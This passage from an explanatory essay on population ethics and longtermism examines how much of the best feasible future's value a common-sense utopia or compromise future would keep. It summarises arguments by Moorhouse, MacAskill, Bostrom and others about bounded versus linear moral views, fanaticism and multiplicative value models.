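# How much of the best possible future's value a compromise or unguided future would keep

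## What is compared, and how a fraction of value is defined

Most work on humanity's long-run future, in ethics and in long-term strategy, is about the risk that humanity won't survive. A smaller body of work is about how good the future will be if humanity does survive, compared with how good it could have been. The gap might be small, but it might also be enormous, even if nearly everyone alive today would be delighted with the future we get.

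In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, illustrate the problem with an example called common-sense utopia. In this future, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and living on Earth or beyond it as they choose. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They bargain instead of going to war, and science continues without endangering the world. Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals and non-biological beings hardly suffer.

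It is hard to name anything that common-sense utopia lacks, but a society of that size could live around one star, and the Milky Way has more than a hundred billion. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a galaxy's worth of flourishing could be billions of times more valuable than a future that never leaves our solar system. So common-sense utopia has either most of the value of the best future humanity could achieve or a tiny fraction of it, depending on what makes a future valuable.

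### Where the question comes from

The starting point for this subject is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003). While humanity stays on one planet, stars burn off energy that could have supported vast numbers of worthwhile lives, and Bostrom used "waste" to mean the cost of this delay. But he concluded that delay matters far less than never settling space at all. For a utilitarian who adds up wellbeing and is neutral about risk, he wrote, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" (quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, 2026). He defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers often use the term for the cost of an expansion that fails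 or goes wrong.

Bostrom's 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" calls the expansion that goes wrong "flawed realisation", one of its four classes of existential catastrophe. In this class, which need not look like a disaster, humanity survives and masters every technology it could want, but it achieves only a small part of the value that was open to it and can no longer fix this.

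Bostrom could leave fairly open how small a part of the best future's value he meant, because he thought the concept of existential risk most useful where likely futures divide rather sharply into very good and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* states this idea exactly, as a claim it calls Dichotomy: possible futures cluster strongly at two values, one near zero and one very high, and no action can move them outside the two clusters. A future that keeps a tenth or a third of the best possible value is a realistic possibility only if Dichotomy is false.

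### The futures on the scale

Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity, or roughly the best of ten thousand ways history could turn out. Such an outcome would be exceptionally lucky but possible, so the standard is lower than perfection or the most that physics would allow.

A percentile needs a probability distribution, and the two authors use the probabilities of an observer far better informed than anyone today, who still can't foresee the results of chaotic processes. If the probabilities were the reader's own at the moment of reading, nobody could ever be wrong about where the top lies. If they changed with events, any policy that improved every possible outcome would also raise the standard by which outcomes are judged. The best feasible future also depends on a moral view, so someone who values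 wilderness and someone who values large happy populations would pick different ones.

On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, a near-best future is worth more than 0.9 and a mostly-great future is worth more than 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill also call a near-best future a "eutopia", from the Greek for "good place". Crossing either threshold adds no extra value, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55.

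Two more terms describe how a future comes about without implying how good it is. In a compromise future, groups with different values each get some of the resources or influence through division, bargaining or trade. For example, one group might fill its galaxies with happy people while another keeps its share as an eternal nature reserve, and each might consider the other's share mostly wasted. In an unguided future, nobody with power tries to bring about what is best overall, and the outcome depends on self-interest, competition or other aims. Such a future could still be pleasant, and it might even be a common-sense utopia if wealth and freedom were enough to produce one.

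### Why extinction is the zero point

A scale of value needs two fixed points before its numbers mean anything. Extinction is a natural choice for the lower one, set at zero. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which sets out the argument behind the same series of essays, counts as value the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe, and if no such life remains, it makes no further difference. Extinction here means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place, so a world of flourishing descendants who are no longer human would not count as extinct. A future with more bad in it than good has a value below zero.

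If we don't use the stars, someone else might, and this affects how much of the future's value we should credit to ourselves. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation if humans alone died out, and about 50% likely that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos if nobody from Earth did. Suppose the universe would contain 10 units of value in the future we get and 100 in the best feasible one, which gives a fraction of 0.1. If 5 units would have existed without us, we add 5 out of a possible 95, and the fraction drops to about 0.05. A mediocre future therefore scores lower when others would use the same resources, because part of its value would have existed anyway.

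### Measuring by gambles

To call one future better than another gives only an order. To give distances as well, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare each future with a gamble between the two ends of the scale. On one side stands a guarantee of some future F. On the other stands a lottery with a probability *p* of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise. If F lies somewhere between the two ends, the lottery is better when *p* is close to 1 and the guarantee is better when *p* is close to 0. At some point in between they are equally good, and that probability is F's fraction of value:

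A future F has value *v*(F) = *p* if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance *p* of the best feasible future and a chance 1 − *p* of extinction.

A future is worth 0.6 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction.

This gives a precise meaning to the claim that a future "falls short". If common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.5, a coin toss between the best feasible future and the end of humanity is better than common-sense utopia for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that this is not intuitively obvious, but they end up thinking that many futures which seem wonderful are worth less than such gambles.

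*Beyond Existential Risk* considers a more lopsided bet, with a 0.1% chance of an extremely good future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. By common-sense intuition, no future is so good that one should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for this bet. Most people will probably agree, but refusing the bet implies only that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.001 of the best feasible future. To count as mostly great, it must also be better than a 50% chance of the best feasible future, and to count as near-best, it must be better than a 90% chance. People's intuitions about those bets are much less certain. Moral theories give very different estimates of the fraction. On a linear view, where twice the resources used equally well give twice the value, it may be less than one in a billion, while on a bounded view, which puts a ceiling on value, it may be close to 1.

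The definition concerns which prospect is better, not what anyone should do. A person can think the coin toss better and still think it very wrong to stake other people's lives on it. The fraction also reflects attitudes to risk, which the gamble doesn't separate from the value of what each future contains. Two people might agree completely about how much happiness, freedom and knowledge each future contains and still arrive at different fractions, because one of them thinks it worse to risk a good thing for a better one.

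### Which moral views have such a number

MacAskill (2025) gives the formal conditions in *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay. The conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, where they apply to a person's preferences. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply them to the relation "better than" among lotteries over futures.

The ranking must be complete, meaning that for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. Someone who thinks a contemplative civilisation and an exploring one are incomparable does not have a complete ranking. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this assumption "very substantive", and it probably excludes more of ordinary moral thinking than the other assumptions do. It doesn't exclude all of it, because the philosopher Erik Carlson has shown that some incomplete rankings still allow measurement by ratios.

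The ranking must also be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Anyone who believes that a chain of small improvements can end somewhere worse than it started has to reject transitivity.

The gamble depends most on continuity, which requires that when one future lies between two others in value, some lottery over the outer two is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose that freedom comes strictly first on some view, so that no amount of comfort outweighs even a small chance of it. A comfortable but unfree future might be better than extinction on this view, yet any lottery between extinction and a free future would be better still, as long as the free future had some chance *p* of happening. Because no positive *p* makes the two options equally good, the formula would give the comfortable future a value of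 zero, the same as extinction, even though it is better than extinction on this view.

Finally, independence requires that if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third prospect. People who care about how a gamble's possible outcomes are spread may reject this. For example, someone who gives extra weight to the worst possible outcome may prefer one prospect to another when each stands alone, but reverse that preference when both carry the same added chance of disaster.

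Some moral views also do not use the idea of a future that is good impartially, from no particular standpoint, so the measure does not apply to them. But a view can meet the conditions without being consequentialist, that is, without judging acts wholly by their outcomes. A person can rank all outcomes in the required way and still hold that some means of reaching the best ones are forbidden. For views that break the conditions, statements such as "this future keeps 30% of the value" have no meaning under this definition, and a defender of the ratios would need a different definition.

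### What a small fraction does not mean

A future with a value of 0.00001 is worth a hundred-thousandth as much as the best possible future, but it could still be good. Suppose, purely for illustration, that today's world would be worth 0.00000001 if it lasted as long as common-sense utopia. The future worth 0.00001 would then be a thousand times better than that. Its people might be free of disease, war and want, and their lives would be no less good even though a far more valuable future had been possible.

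MacAskill similarly suggests that the step from today's world to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best feasible future. He counts only human lives here, and including animals might make today's world a good deal worse, given the scale of suffering on factory farms. People in common-sense utopia need not feel the shortfall. For example, members of a society that stays small when it could have spread through a galaxy have no reason to complain if living in a larger one would not have made them better off.

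Large fractions can mislead too. On a linear view, a future with 0.9 of the best possible future's value could still fall short of it by many millions of times the value of common-sense utopia.

### One future, the average, and the odds

People who ask how much of the best future we will get may mean any of three quantities: the value of one given future, the average value over all futures in which humanity survives, or the chance that a surviving humanity gets a mostly-great future, meaning one whose value passes some threshold such as 0.5. The same average can go with different chances of a mostly-great future. If one in five surviving futures is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing, the average is 0.2 and the chance is 20%. If every surviving future is worth 0.2, the average is the same but the chance is zero.

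Under Dichotomy, with its upper cluster near 1, the average and the chance would nearly coincide, so confusing them would do little harm. Otherwise, confusing them can lead to bad choices. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a strong world government that would cut this century's risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would also make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If the surviving future without that government is worth 1 unit, the expected value is 0.99 units without the government and 0.95 with it. Someone who looked only at the odds of avoiding catastrophe would still choose the government.

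Forethought treats the value of the future as roughly the chance of survival multiplied by the average value if we survive. With an 80% chance of survival and an average of 0.1, the product is 0.08. Removing all risk to survival would raise it to 0.1, while raising the average to 1 without changing the risk would raise it to 0.8.

The average also depends on which surviving worlds go into it. Forethought imagines two equally likely states of the world, one well run, with an average of 0.19 and a 2% risk of catastrophe, and one badly run, with an average of 0.01 and a 38% risk. The overall average is 0.1. But a catastrophe that somebody narrowly prevents would probably have happened in the badly run world, so the average over futures rescued this way is about 0.019.

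"Survival" needs care for the same reason. In its calculations, Forethought does not count a future as surviving if something this century has made it almost certain that the future's value will be within 0.001 of zero. On a moral view that values common-sense utopia at 0.00001, a humanity that settled into it permanently this century would not count as surviving. That future, with its hundred billion happy people, would count as an existential catastrophe and be left out of the average over surviving futures.

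## How the shape of a moral view sets the worth of a good but imperfect future

Under a given moral view, the fraction of the best possible future's value that common-sense utopia achieves depends on how value adds up. For example, it depends on whether a second galaxy of happy people is worth as much as the first, and whether happiness in one place can make up for suffering in another.

Moorhouse and MacAskill sort moral views by how likely a mostly-great future would be, by that view's standards, if humanity survived and people tried no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is morally best. They call a view fussy if such a future would be very unlikely, say less than 1%, and easygoing if it would be fairly likely. Fussiness comes in degrees, and it depends partly on facts about the world, since a demanding moral view would be less fussy if the futures it favours tended to happen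 anyway.

The two authors conclude that easygoing views are probably wrong. They argue by elimination, finding one kind of view after another to be either fussy or implausible. Some steps are mathematical and hold for anyone who accepts the definitions. Others are judgements about which moral views are plausible, and a reader could reasonably reject them.

### Views without a ceiling

On an unbounded view, there is no limit to how valuable a world could be. The most value a civilisation can get from its resources might then grow in proportion to those resources, or faster, or more slowly. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss only proportional, or linear, growth at length. They think faster growth is very implausible, partly because it would make a high risk of extinction worth accepting for the chance of settling space slightly sooner. They also set aside slower growth, which they think has almost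 all the problems of both bounded and linear views.

But some of the slow-growth views they drop are not very fussy about scale. Suppose the value humanity adds grows with the logarithm of the number of well-used stars, so that every doubling adds the same amount. MacAskill puts the number of stars within reach at about 10^22. Going from one star to all of them takes about 73 doublings, and filling the Milky Way takes about 36.5, so an ideal society that never left our galaxy would have about half the value. This view may well be implausible, but that would have to be the reason for rejecting it, rather than fussiness about scale.

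Linear views are separable, meaning that at large enough scales, total value is the sum of each region's value, and a region's value doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If nobody else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the best feasible future's value. Common-sense utopia around a single star would achieve about one part in 10^22, even if it made the best possible use of that star.

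On a linear view, a civilisation that spreads everywhere could still fall far short of the best possible future. The fraction of value it achieves is the share of reachable resources it uses, multiplied by how good its uses are compared with the best ones. A civilisation that used 70% of the resources 70% as well as possible would achieve 49% of the best possible future's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect most uses to be far less than 70% as good as the best, because they think value per unit of resources has a heavy-tailed distribution. The arithmetic follows from the definition of a linear view, but the heavy-tailed distribution is a conjecture.

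### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

Someone who finds linear views too demanding might hold that value has a ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural version puts the ceiling on the universe as a whole. On this version, the more good things the universe already contains, the less value another one adds. This might seem to imply that humanity could get most of the available value with a small part of the available resources.

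They argue that it doesn't follow, because the universe is so big. On leading cosmological theories, the part we can observe is tiny compared with the whole, which may even be infinite, so a vast number of alien civilisations very likely exist in it. Anything humanity does therefore moves the total only a short way along the curve, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch.

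Suppose, for example, that a universe with *x* units of good has the value *x*/(1 + *x*), which approaches a maximum of 1 as *x* grows, and that humanity could add up to 10 units. In an otherwise empty universe, adding 5 units would achieve 92% of the value of adding 10. In a universe that already contains 1,000 units, adding 5 would achieve just over 50%, close to the 50% it would achieve on a linear view.

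Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give formal results of this kind for theories on which the value of a world isn't simply a sum of what each individual contributes. If there is a large enough background population that our choices don't affect, many of these theories agree in practice with some theory on which it is a sum. Average utilitarianism, on which a world is as good as the average wellbeing in it, is a simple example. Suppose *N* people exist elsewhere with average wellbeing *A*, and we add *n* people with total wellbeing *T*. The average changes by

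(*T* − *nA*) / (*N* + *n*).

When *N* is enormous, *n* barely changes the denominator, so the sign and size of the change depend on *T* − *nA*. Each new person in effect contributes their wellbeing minus *A*. This makes average utilitarianism behave like a critical-level view, on which a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds a certain level. Doubling the number of such lives then doubles the value they add. Tarsney and Thomas also argue that real background populations may be large enough for these results to matter in practice.

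They claim convergence for a wide range of theories, which is less than all of them, and the argument about short stretches of a curve has a gap too. Humanity's contribution has to be small compared with the distance over which the curve bends, and this can fail even when the contribution is small compared with the universe. Take the curve

f(*x*) = 1 − 2^(−*x*),

on which each unit closes half of the remaining distance to the ceiling. If *W* units already exist, adding *h* more raises the value by 2^(−*W*) × (1 − 2^(−*h*)). A large background shrinks every human contribution by the same factor, which drops out when we compare one human future with another. Adding 5 units achieves 97% of what adding 10 would, no matter how large the background is, as long as we know its size. So a ceiling on the whole universe leads to fussiness on many curves, but it doesn't on this one.

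### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

A moral view can also keep value bounded by capping the difference humanity makes, whatever else the universe contains. The value of the next galaxy we settle then doesn't depend on what happens in distant galaxies.

A ceiling on value makes a view easygoing only if it is set somewhere near the scale of a common-sense utopia. If one unit on the curve f(*x*) is the amount of good in a common-sense utopia, then one such utopia is worth 0.5, which is right at the mostly-great threshold, two are worth 0.75, and ten are worth 0.999. If one unit is instead ten billion ideally used galaxies, the whole reachable universe holds only two units, and an ideal Milky Way has about one part in 11 billion of the total value, hardly better than the one part in 20 billion it has on a linear view.

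With a ceiling that low, a large enough civilisation could waste most of its stars, or get things right only rarely, and still approach the ceiling. In a compromise future, a group that received a billionth of the reachable stars would have about 10^13 of them, far more than it needed to reach nearly full value by its own standards. On a linear view, the same share would be worth at most a billionth of full value. But how good the group considers the whole future also depends on what others do with their shares, especially whether those shares contain anything it considers bad.

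### Adding goods and bads jointly or separately

A bounded view can include bads, such as lives full of suffering, in two ways. On a joint view, one first subtracts all the bads from all the goods, weighted by how much they matter, and then applies the curve to the result. On a separate view, one applies the curve to the goods and the bads separately, and then subtracts.

Suppose humanity can have either 10 units of good along with 1 unit of bad, or 5 units of good and no bads. Using f(*x*) = 1 − 2^(−*x*) for goods and its mirror image for bads, the results are:

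| | 10 goods and 1 bad | 5 goods and no bads |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | f(9) = 0.998 | f(5) = 0.969 |
| Separate | f(10) − f(1) = 0.499 | f(5) = 0.969 |

The mixed future is slightly better on the joint view and much worse on the separate view. The exact numbers depend on the curve, but a mixed future whose goods outweigh its bads always scores higher on the joint view if the curve starts at zero, each further unit adds less than the last, and the curve for bads mirrors the one for goods. Under these conditions, f(*g* − *b*) is greater than f(*g*) − f(*b*).

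On a view that values goods and bads on separate curves, tiny amounts of bad become decisive in a large civilisation. Its goods are so plentiful that their value is near its ceiling, and more goods add almost nothing. Its bads are still few, so they lie on the steep early part of their curve, where each further unit lowers the total value a lot.

MacAskill illustrates this with a civilisation spread across all 10^22 reachable stars. He assumes that goods and bads count symmetrically and that common-sense utopia gets at least halfway to the ceiling. If one part in 10^22 of the civilisation's resources goes to bads, they add up to a star system's worth, which is at least halfway to the limit on bads. The future then isn't mostly great, even if everything else in it is perfect. With the curve above, its value is almost exactly 2^(−*b*), where *b* is the number of star systems' worth of bads.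 The value is 0.5 with one, 0.25 with two and 0.001 with ten. To be near-best, the civilisation would have to keep its bads below about 0.15 of a star system's worth.

The threshold of one part in 10^22 depends on the best feasible future being almost free of bads. It might not be, since the "best feasible" future is only about the best of ten thousand ways history could go. If that future contained five star systems' worth of bads, a future with six would have half its value, and a future with one would be better than the "best feasible" standard. The exact threshold could therefore change a lot, but each additional star system's worth of bads would still halve the value of a civilisation that filled the reachable universe.

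This has a strange consequence. Imagine a society that devotes 1% of its resources to bads and 99% to goods, and that spreads by copying itself exactly:

| Star systems settled | Value on the joint view | Value on the separate view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

On the separate view, the society first becomes nearly ideal and then nearly worthless, although the proportion of good to bad never changes. Someone might accept this, for example because they think no amount of extra happiness elsewhere can make up for a whole star system of misery. It is a serious drawback, but Moorhouse and MacAskill still regard separate addition as the more natural method.

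They also doubt that bads have a limit. Near such a limit, a separate view would justify adding any amount of further suffering if a small quantity of goods were added too. A joint view would justify a 50–50 gamble between adding vastly more suffering and adding just enough goods to compensate for the existing suffering. If the limit on bads is much further from zero than the limit on goods, or if bads have no limit, a separate view becomes even fussier. If the limit on bads is a hundred times as far from zero, less than a hundredth of a star system's worth of bads would be enough to prevent a mostly-great future.

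### What the remaining easygoing view costs

Moorhouse and MacAskill find that the only easygoing bounded views are joint views with a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes. They think these views face serious objections.

If common-sense utopia is near-best and goods can cancel bads, a small change can tip a future from worthless to near-best. Suppose that *N* units of good balance one unit of bad, and that a future contains a million galaxies of bads, *N* million galaxies of goods, and one common-sense utopia around a single star. The galaxies cancel out, leaving a net total of one common-sense utopia, so the whole future is near-best. Without that one star, it would be no better than extinction. A linear view also lets goods cancel bads, but there the extra star is worth only about one part in 10^22.

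Moorhouse and MacAskill find it hard to believe that so small a change could matter so much. But a separate view with a low ceiling is just as sensitive to a single star system, as the previous table suggests. The problem arises on a joint view only when goods and bads almost cancel out, whereas on a separate view it arises in any large civilisation with at most a few star systems' worth of bads, however many goods it has. Tipping is therefore a weaker reason to prefer separate addition than it first appears.

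A different objection applies to any ceiling on the difference humanity makes. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some level. It seems hard to deny that the dominating prospect is better. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, show how caring about one's own difference can lead to the opposite ranking. In their example, somebody flips a fair coin, and the goodness of the world depends on the coin and on what the agent does:

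| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + *x* |

Options A and B each give a 50% chance of 10, but the other 50% is a chance of 20 under A and 20 + *x* under B, so B dominates A for any positive *x*. Now suppose an agent judges the options by the difference she makes, which is 10 either way under A, and either 0 or 20 + *x* under B. If she uses the curve f, A is worth 0.999 and B is worth less than 0.5, however large *x* is, so she prefers A even though B is the better prospect for the world.

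Greaves and colleagues aim this argument at people who are averse to risk in the difference they make, and MacAskill notes that it works equally well against a ceiling on that difference. Applied to humanity as a whole, "do nothing" would mean extinction, and aliens might produce the 10 units after heads. Arithmetic shows that B dominates A, but one could reject the principle that a dominating prospect must be better.

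In another of their examples, two people each choose between a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky project that saves either four lives or none. The risks are arranged so that if both choose the risky project, exactly one succeeds. If each is averse enough to making no difference, both will choose the safe project. Together they will save four lives and do some harm, when the risky projects would have saved four lives without the harm. Two civilisations that each put a low upper limit on the value of their own contribution could make the same mistake.

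Greaves and colleagues conclude only that such preferences aren't purely benevolent, meaning that they don't follow what is better for the world. They don't call the preferences morally inappropriate. A defender of the easygoing view could therefore say that humans are allowed to care especially about how well their own civilisation does. But this reply fits the fraction of value badly, because that fraction comes from asking which prospect is better overall.

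The curve f avoids the dominance problem if we apply it to the whole universe, because a higher total is then always better. As the earlier calculation showed, it also remains easygoing about scale if we know what else the universe contains. But a human future with a net total of 10 units of bad would then be worse than extinction by about a thousand times the most that humanity could gain. A one-in-a-thousand chance of such a future would be enough to make extinction the better prospect.

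Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a similar worry about their own remaining view. If the value of goods has a low limit, and the badness of bads has a much higher limit or none, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one. In their illustration, extinction has a value of 0, the best feasible future 1, and the worst −10,000. If humanity would otherwise get the best feasible future, any chance of the worst one above 1 in 10,001 would make extinction better. They conclude that the most plausible easygoing bounded view looks unusually likely to favour extinction, which they call strange. MacAskill adds that this might not follow if aliens would settle our part of the cosmos in our absence and would be more likely than humanity to make it terrible.

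This leaning towards extinction comes from limiting goods much more tightly than bads and has little to do with adding them jointly. A view that adds them separately under the same limits has the same problem, usually to a worse degree, because its goods can't cancel any of its bads before the curve applies. So the worry counts against low ceilings in general and doesn't help to decide between joint and separate addition.

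### Tiny chances of enormous value

People look for a ceiling on value because linear views seem fanatical. On these views, a tiny chance of something vast can outweigh a guarantee of something wonderful. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. On a linear view, the gamble is better by a factor of about 10^17. They grant that something about this verdict is intuitively wrong.

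Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show what it takes to avoid such conclusions. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a one in 10^21 chance of working, and dies that night.

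"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" proves that every theory of uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unwelcome features. On a reckless theory, any guaranteed payoff, however good, is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of some larger finite payoff. On a timid theory, there are slight drops in probability that no increase in the payoff can make up for. A theory can avoid both only by giving up transitivity. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough payoff can always make up for a slight drop in probability, so a series of steps can lead from a certainty to a tiny chance, with each prospect better than the last. If the theory is also transitive, the tiny chance is better than the certainty, and the theory is reckless.

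Anyone who measures fractions of value by gambles has already accepted transitivity, so they must accept either recklessness or timidity. Beckstead and Thomas also show that if prospects are as good as their expected value, a theory is reckless exactly when the value of payoffs has no upper bound, and timid otherwise. Linear views are therefore reckless and bounded views are timid, so rejecting fanaticism means accepting timidity.

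Timidity also has some odd results. Suppose one coin toss gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails, while another gives 10^80 years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is close enough to the ceiling on value, the first toss is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the additional happy years. Timid theories can also favour long shots. Suppose people in a utopia believe their history was equally good, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a horrible past. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole world, a policy that helps a few people only if the conspiracy is real may be better than one that helps everyone if it isn't, because a world with a good past is already near the ceiling.

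Timidity also makes the ranking of our options depend on things we can't affect. With a ceiling on the value of the universe, relieving extreme poverty for hundreds of millions of people could be almost worthless because a lot went well in remote galaxies long ago. If the ceiling is instead on the difference humanity makes, the distant galaxies no longer matter, but the view conflicts with stochastic dominance. Beckstead and Thomas say that the objections Greaves and colleagues developed against risk aversion extend to all timid views based only on the difference one makes.

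Reckless theories face problems that are just as hard. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so someone who maximizes expected value would prefer it to any result it could produce, and would give up whatever they won for another try. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for every reckless theory, including those that don't use expected value.

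They also show that, given some weak assumptions, reckless theories lead to an obsession with infinity, where any chance of an infinite payoff is better than a certain finite one. This breaks the continuity condition on which the fraction of value depends. If infinite value is possible, a finite future no longer has a positive fraction of the best future's value, so figures such as one part in 20 billion make sense only if we leave out infinite payoffs. MacAskill considers a utilitarian who tries to maximise the chance of infinite value and therefore gains less and less from extra resources. He argues that this view would still be very fussy, because the future would have to pursue a highly specific and unusual aim.

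### The intuitions behind an easygoing view

Many people would reject the linear verdict on common-sense utopia without having a theory that value has a ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe "easygoing liberalism", the view that it matters most that people get to live the lives they want. On this view, it doesn't matter too much what people choose, so abundance and freedom are basically enough for a mostly-great future. Ceilings on particular goods also have philosophical support. Beckstead and Thomas cite Bernard Williams for a classic statement of the view that additional years of happy life have bounded value, although they are sceptical of it themselves.

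Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people who imagine an abundant, free society may be overlooking serious flaws. If only conscious experience matters, a society devoted to friendship and learning might use up resources that could have supported far more happiness. But if friendship and learning matter in their own right, a future of blissful machines without either could lose almost all of the possible value. A free and wealthy society could also own digital minds as property, and whether that is a catastrophe depends on what those minds are like and what we owe them.

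They also suggest a psychological explanation for why common-sense utopia seems so close to the best possible future. People often think one more thing would make their lives nearly perfect, then get it and notice how much better life could still be. The same could happen to a society that reached its utopia. This gives some reason to distrust the intuition, but doesn't show that it is false.

Beckstead and Thomas offer a similar reason to distrust the intuition against recklessness, since people find it hard to grasp payoffs that grow without limit. But such doubts apply equally to the case against easygoing views. The objection about tipping depends on the intuition that one additional star shouldn't matter when we weigh a million galaxies of suffering against even more galaxies of happiness. If our intuitions about enormous quantities are unreliable, this one is as suspect as the feeling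 that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future could be.

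## Probability models of how value is spread over possible futures

A moral view assigns a value to every possible future. To work out how much value to expect if humanity survives, we also need to know how likely each future is. Nobody has data on this, so people use simple probability models. They assume something about where value comes from and calculate how it would be spread over possible futures. The calculations show which assumptions matter most, but not whether the assumptions are right.

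### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future might be the product of several fairly independent factors. Under total utilitarianism, for example, value is the number of people multiplied by their average wellbeing, so a vast civilisation is worth almost nothing if its members are barely capable of happiness. Someone who cares less about scale might multiply happiness, autonomy and diversity instead. On that view, a future of happy and free clones would fall far short of the ideal.

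When factors multiply, one low score can make the product low even if the other scores are high. In the two authors' example, a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average score is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. If the third score had been 0.9, the product would have been 0.64.

A single mistake could plausibly lose that much value. MacAskill imagines a society that gives each year 2% less weight than the year before, although every year actually matters equally. He suggests that it would accept a benefit next year in exchange for a loss half as large in every year from 2250 until civilisation ends, a million years from now. The losses would add up to about 500,000 times the benefit. With these numbers, the society would refuse, because the years from 2250 onwards together have about 2.4 times the weight of the present year, so the losses would slightly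 outweigh the benefit. But it would accept if the losses began 20 years later.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give a toy model in which a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the product averages 0.5^5, or about 0.03. The median is about 0.009, the 75th percentile is 0.034 and the 99.9th percentile is 0.48.

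MacAskill explains the result with geometry, treating each factor as the random length of one side of a shape. With one factor, the shape is a line, which has a 50% chance of covering more than half of the unit length. With two, it is a rectangle, which has a 15% chance of covering more than half of the unit square. With three, it is a cuboid, which has only a 3% chance of filling more than half of the unit cube. With five factors, the chance that the product exceeds 0.5 is less than 0.1%.

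The essay uses the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future in this example, although it defines the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile, which is 0.64 in this model. The choice matters a little because a future's value is measured as a fraction of the best feasible future's value, not of a perfect score. The average future is worth about 0.07 using the 99.9th percentile and about 0.05 using the 99.99th.

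The inputs matter much more:

| Factors | Average product | 99.99th percentile | Average future's fraction of value | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five, independent, from 0 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| Ten, independent, from 0 to 1 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.009 | 0.08% |
| Five, independent, from 0.5 to 1 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 8% |
| Five, perfectly correlated, from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 13% |

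Going from five factors to ten divides the average product by 32 but divides the fraction of value by only about 5.5, because doing well on ten factors at once is so rare that the best feasible future also gets a low score.

The results depend on inputs that nobody has a good way to choose. Correlation between the factors raises the chance of a mostly-great future from 0.6% to 13%. Some correlation seems likely, since a society that thinks carefully about what it owes to digital minds would probably also think carefully about population size. If no factor can fall below 0.5, the average future keeps more than a quarter of the best possible future's value.

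Most of the pessimism in this model comes from the assumption that the factors multiply. If value were the average of the same five independent factors instead of their product, the average future would be worth 0.55 of the best feasible one, and 62% of futures would be mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use analogies to support the idea that value is a product of many factors. Individual wealth is roughly lognormal, as we would expect if it were such a product. Someone whose life goes well except for severe depression or chronic pain may have wellbeing closer to the median than to that of the best lives. The wealth example shows that some things multiply, but wealth is valuable only as a means to other ends. The wellbeing example is more relevant, though it depends on a judgement about how much one serious problem takes away from a life. For a total utilitarian, population and average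 wellbeing multiply by definition, but it is much less clear that happiness and diversity do.

The model also has no futures worse than extinction, and we can't include them simply by letting factors go below zero, because two negative factors would multiply to give a good future.

### Resources, values and efficiency

The toy model doesn't say what the factors are. *Good v. Optimal Futures*, an online essay about whether to make a good future or an extremely good one more likely, prompted one proposal. In the comments on *Good v. Optimal Futures*, a reader called athowes writes the value of the future as

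Resources × Values × Efficiency.

Resources are the matter, space and time available to humanity. Values are people's ethical beliefs about how best to use them, and efficiency is how well people can turn resources into what they value.

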